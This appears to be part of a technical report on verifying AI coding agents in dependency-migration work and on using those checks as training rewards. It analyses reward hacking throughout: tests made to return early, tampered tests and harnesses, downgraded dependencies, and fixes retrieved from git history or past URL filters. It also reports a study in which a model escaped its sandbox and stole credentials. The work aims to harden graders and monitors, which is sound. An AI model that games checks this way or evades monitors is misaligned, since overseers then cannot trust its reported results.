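Spotify also kept running the deciding build away from the agent. InfoQ reports that Honk pushes its changes to GitHub, where a separate service builds them, and opens a pull request only after the build passes. This stops an agent from passing because of changes to its own machine, but a downgrade written into `pom.xml` is still pushed with the rest of the code. By then Honk was producing 1,000 merged pull requests every ten days, and human review had become the bottleneck.

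*Hybrid LLM-Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (2026) describes two migration systems. In the one for the build tool CMake, the model only extracts facts about a project, and fixed templates turn them into the new build files, so the model cannot write a stub or edit a test. The other system, for Python packaging, lets the model edit files directly. In both, ordinary scripts check the result and send any errors back to the model up to three times. A read-only model call then writes the pull request's description, including any remaining warnings, and a central team reviews the requests in batches.

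## Using the checks as a training reward

When a check's 1 or 0 serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, a gap in the check does more damage than it would in a benchmark. If one run in a hundred passes by a shortcut, the benchmark's score is about one percentage point too high. In training, that run gets the same reward as a real migration, so the model becomes slightly more likely to take the shortcut next time.

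### When a shortcut pays

Suppose an agent that migrates honestly passes 50% of the time, and one that makes failing tests return early passes 90% of the time. Let *c* be the share of early returns that the checks catch and score as 0. The shortcut then earns 0.9 × (1 − *c*) on average, while honest work earns 0.5. The two are equal when

*c* = 1 − 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.44.

The shortcut pays better until the checks catch about 44% of its uses. On harder migrations, where honest work passes less often, they have to catch more:

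| Honest pass rate | Share of shortcuts the checks must catch |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 0% | 100% |

The last row applies to tasks like the 65 in DepBench that no configuration solved. If an agent can't pass honestly, any shortcut that sometimes works is the better choice.

Penalizing caught runs lowers the threshold. If a caught run scores −1 instead of 0, the shortcut earns 0.9 × (1 − *c*) − *c* on average, so in the first example the checks need to catch only 21% of its uses. The penalty also applies to honest runs that the checks flag by mistake.

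The 44% applies to each shortcut separately. Suppose the checks catch every deleted test but no early returns. The early return still earns 0.9, so training will favour it, even if agents start out using the two equally often and the checks therefore catch half of all shortcuts, which is more than 44%.

### One passing run in a group of eight

Many labs train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares a group of attempts at the same task. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) works through its arithmetic. GRPO gives each attempt an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how much the rewards differ). Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

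Say an agent attempts a migration eight times. Seven runs work honestly but leave one test failing, and the eighth makes that test return early. The average reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(1 × 7)/8, or about 0.331. The advantages are:

- (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ +2.65 for the run with the shortcut
- (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38 for each honest run

Training now favours the early return and discourages what the honest runs did, even if they had repaired nearly all the code. If the shortcut had failed the check, all eight runs would have scored 0 and the group would have provided no training signal. If three of the honest runs had also passed, they and the shortcut run would each have had the same advantage of +1.

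The advantage of 2.65 overstates this group's effect. Bay and Yearick prove that the size of a group's total update is proportional to the standard deviation, so this group moves the model about two thirds as far as an evenly split one. Their paper also covers two variants of the algorithm, both of which would still reinforce the shortcut here. Dr. GRPO skips dividing by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +0.875 and −0.125, and DAPO discards groups in which every run scored the same.

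Even a rare shortcut can turn up during training. If a model takes a shortcut in 1% of its runs, about 7.7% of groups of eight runs will contain at least one run with the shortcut. With one group per task, that is about 77 groups over 1,000 tasks.

### Errors that a model can learn to repeat

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that random mistakes in a check mainly slow learning down, as long as correct work passes at a higher rate than incorrect work. But the gaps in migration checks are mostly consistent rather than random. MigrationBench's test rules, for example, miss an early return every time.

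*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of consistent checking mistakes by training small models on arithmetic problems with a deliberately faulty checker. In one version, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to start answers with it, and its real accuracy stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code and invent the output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

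The checker's initial error rate didn't predict the damage. A checker that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the correct value did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that the most important factor is whether the model can find and reproduce an error. They note that the model in the arithmetic experiments did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

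However, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found little harm from training with weak tests. Zhang trained the same small model in two ways on 250 short Python problems, once with the original tests, about three per problem, and once with about 105 different tests per problem. The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, and nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs. Yet the two trained models differed by only 0.20 points on new problems, and wrong passes did not become more common over 400 training steps.

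The results probably differ because Zhang's wrong programs were ordinary mistakes, each specific to one problem, so the model had no general trick to learn. A migration agent that learns to set `testFailureIgnore` can use it in any Maven project. In that respect, migration shortcuts are more like the word "Certainly" than like Zhang's bugs, although both experiments used small models and problems far shorter than a migration.

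### What the Qwen team found in its training runs

The best evidence from coding agents comes from *The Verification Horizon*, in which the Qwen team at Alibaba describes training a version of Qwen-Turbo on tasks built from GitHub pull requests that resolve a reported issue. The tasks are mainly bug fixes, not migrations. The team first hardened the environment by removing commits made after the pull request and turning off the network for tasks that didn't need it. An automated reviewer then checked the trajectories for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour.

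| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate of those runs |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 59.99% |
| Retrieving a published solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Searching outside sources for the fix | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Patching with the grader in mind | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Tampering with what the tests expect | 3.69% | 47.29% |
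| Tampering with the test harness | 8.25% | 41.47% |

Test tampering includes weakened assertions, rewritten snapshots and added skips. Harness tampering includes changes to test selection, timeouts and dependency pins. Runs with either kind passed less often than average, while runs that retrieved a published solution passed more often.

The Qwen team's explanation is that hardening had removed much of the reward for tampering. Another possibility is that agents tamper when they are already stuck, which would lower the pass rate in any environment. The grader also used tests from the original pull request, so editing the visible tests may have helped the agent little. Such edits could help much more in a migration where the grader runs the tests as the agent left them.

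The category behind the 3.69% is broad, so the figure is not a rate of cheating. In the team's own example of test tampering, an agent on a Django task created a separate test file to reproduce a bug. The harness category would fit migration even worse, because it counts a changed dependency pin as tampering, and an upgrade requires changing the pin. A reviewer of migrations would need to check whether the version went up or down.

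### Monitoring the run as well as the result

The Qwen team responded with a monitor that reads the whole trajectory. It logs the agent's commands, network requests, Git operations, opened and edited files, and final patch, then compares them with a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original pull request. Each pattern specifies what evidence to look for, what answer might leak, and how to respond. When a run matches a high-risk pattern, the training algorithm lowers its reward.

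The team updates the list of shortcuts during training. At regular intervals, it samples runs from the current model, giving priority to those that passed or triggered the monitor. A reviewing agent reads these runs for new shortcuts, and the team adds any that recur to the list before training continues.

They compared Qwen-Turbo with and without this monitoring on three versions of SWE-bench. The table gives the averages. The third row is the sum of the first two.

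| Result | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without triggering the monitor | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| Triggered the monitor, passed or not | 37.76% | 1.31% |

With monitoring during training, the model almost stopped passing through known shortcuts and solved many more tasks without them, but its total pass rate fell by 7.7 points. An evaluator who looked only at test results would have chosen the model trained without monitoring. That model's pass rate could stay high during training while the share of its passes without a known shortcut fell sharply.

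These results depend on the monitor's definition of a shortcut. A pass counted as clean if the monitor didn't trigger, and the same monitor supplied the training penalty. If the model had learned a shortcut that no pattern described, its passes would have counted as clean. The regular reviews make this less likely, but a reviewer that played no part in training would give a better estimate. The patterns the team describes concern retrieving solutions, so the 0.56% doesn't show how well a monitor would catch early returns or stubbed code.

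For migrations, a monitor's main advantage is that it can detect steps that don't appear in the final diff, such as an upgrade that the agent tried and then reversed. The monitor should still check how the run ends, because an honest agent might briefly restore the old version to compare the program's behaviour.

### Downloading packages without downloading the answer

Agents finding a published solution is a particular problem for migration tasks. An agent needs internet access to download the new library and read its documentation, but the project's maintainers may have published the same upgrade online.

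The strictest option is to turn off the network and replace the repository's history with a single commit, as *CodeLift* (2026) does in both training and testing. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) rejects a complete network ban because agents need packages and documentation. It instead uses a filter that blocks any command containing both a link to the repository and a tool such as `git`, `curl` or `wget`, and returns an explanation to the agent.

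After inspecting trajectories by hand, the report's researchers concluded that the filter had effectively eliminated the problem. A few months later, *The Verification Horizon* still counted retrieved solutions in 4.32% of runs, but it doesn't specify whether the same filter was in use. In one example, the agent requested a pull request's diff from `patch-diff.githubusercontent.com`, which a filter that looked only for `github.com` would miss.

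An evaluator who deletes only a repository's visible branches may leave the solution in its history. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists commands that frontier models used in 20 coding tasks to look for later work. A cloned repository can keep copies of remote branches with commits made after the task's starting point. Git may also store commits that no branch points to, and `git fsck` can find them.

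Blocking these commands during training may stop a model from learning to use them well. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes an agent whose training environment intercepted attempts to fetch the reference solution and returned a warning. When the researchers later lifted the restriction on Git commands, the agent's score fell slightly. They think it had never learned to exploit the Git history, so its attempts to do so worked less well than ordinary problem-solving.

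In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes a test harness built by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. The harness deletes the `.git` directory before the agent starts, creates a new repository with one commit, and restores the original history only for scoring. It also blocks all network access except through a proxy that allows downloads from approved package registries.

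Jain used a model to audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro in the ordinary harness. According to the audit, 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix; 57% of all runs copied it from the public web and 9% extracted it from the Git history. In the strict harness, Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point.

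If 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successes came from retrieval, they made up about 55 points of its score. Its score dropped by only 14 points, so it could apparently solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. In training, however, looking up the answer would earn the same reward as solving the task, so the reward would do little to encourage the model to practise the harder work of solving it.

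The drop measures the combined effect of the restrictions, and some of it could come from losing access to legitimate documentation. Jain also notes that the size of the drop depends on the prompt, and that the model made more attempts to cheat when it was told to keep working without stopping.

A registry allow-list suits migration tasks well, with two additions. The evaluator can put the dependency's release notes and upgrade guide in the agent's container, so the agent doesn't need the web to read them. The evaluator also has to hide later releases of the project itself, because if the project is a published library, its next version on Maven Central may contain the finished upgrade. Many of FreshBrew's projects are probably libraries. Blocking the project's own package name would stop the agent from downloading that version. A date limit like TimeMachine-bench's could work too, if it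 falls after the release of the new dependency version and before the project's own upgrade.

### The cost of rejecting honest work

Stricter checks catch more shortcuts, but they also reject some honest migrations, which makes shortcuts relatively more attractive. In the first example, suppose a new check wrongly rejects 16% of honest passes, the rate at which Hong and colleagues' audit judge wrongly rejected genuine migrations. The reward for honest work then falls from 0.5 to 0.42, and the share of shortcuts that the checks must catch rises from 44% to 53%. The new check is worth adding only if it catches enough extra shortcuts to make up for this.

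Wrong rejections generally do less harm than wrong passes. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving at arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi also cite a code-generation experiment with two faulty checkers, both with a *J* of 0.3. The model scored 20.8 with an accurate checker, 16.0 when the errors were mostly wrong rejections, and 14.6 when they were mostly wrong passes.

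A migration agent could easily adapt to some strict rules. Under MigrationBench's name rule, it can learn not to rename tests, and little is lost. But if a check rejects every correct solution to a certain kind of task, the agent gets no useful reward on those tasks and can't learn to do them. A ban on all test edits would have this effect on upgrades that require test changes.

Some tasks have faulty tests that reject honest work. The Qwen team used another model to find tasks whose instructions were unclear or didn't match the tests. One test required a misspelled output message, which no agent could have guessed from the five-word instruction. Removing the faulty tasks improved the trained model's results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

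Tasks that the team's model never solved were much more likely to be faulty. This gives trainers a second reason to review or drop migration tasks that no honest run passes. Besides wasting computing time, such tasks can reward only runs that take shortcuts.

New checks need testing too. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which 61.9% of the replacement tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference solution. An evaluator can catch such defects by running each new check on a migration known to be correct. Careful hardening can reduce exploits without reducing honest success. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of tool-using agents in which it cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% while task success stayed the same.

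The most thorough checks are too slow to use on every training run. Hong and colleagues' six verifying agents, for example, each get an hour per submission. Egashira and colleagues used an accurate checker on some training steps and the faulty one on the rest. Using the accurate checker on one step in ten was mostly enough to get a stalled model improving again. To prevent the collapse caused by "python", every second step had to use the accurate checker, and the model still used the word. An occasional full audit may therefore protect an agent's ability to migrate without removing its habit of taking shortcuts.

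### Effects beyond the training tasks

Learning shortcuts may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) found that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Cheating emerged consistently in most of their set-ups, but wider misbehaviour varied between models and tests. In both studies, the researchers had told the models about the cheats beforehand, in the prompt or through made-up training documents. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, an August 2026 follow-up at Anthropic, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a large model on 80 production environments they knew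 were open to cheating. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox and stole credentials to get an answer key, but it appeared well behaved in tests with no clear grader to satisfy. These studies used deliberately bad training conditions, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on migration tasks alone, so a few gaps in a migration check may have much milder effects. Anthropic has since renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour, and reports that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.
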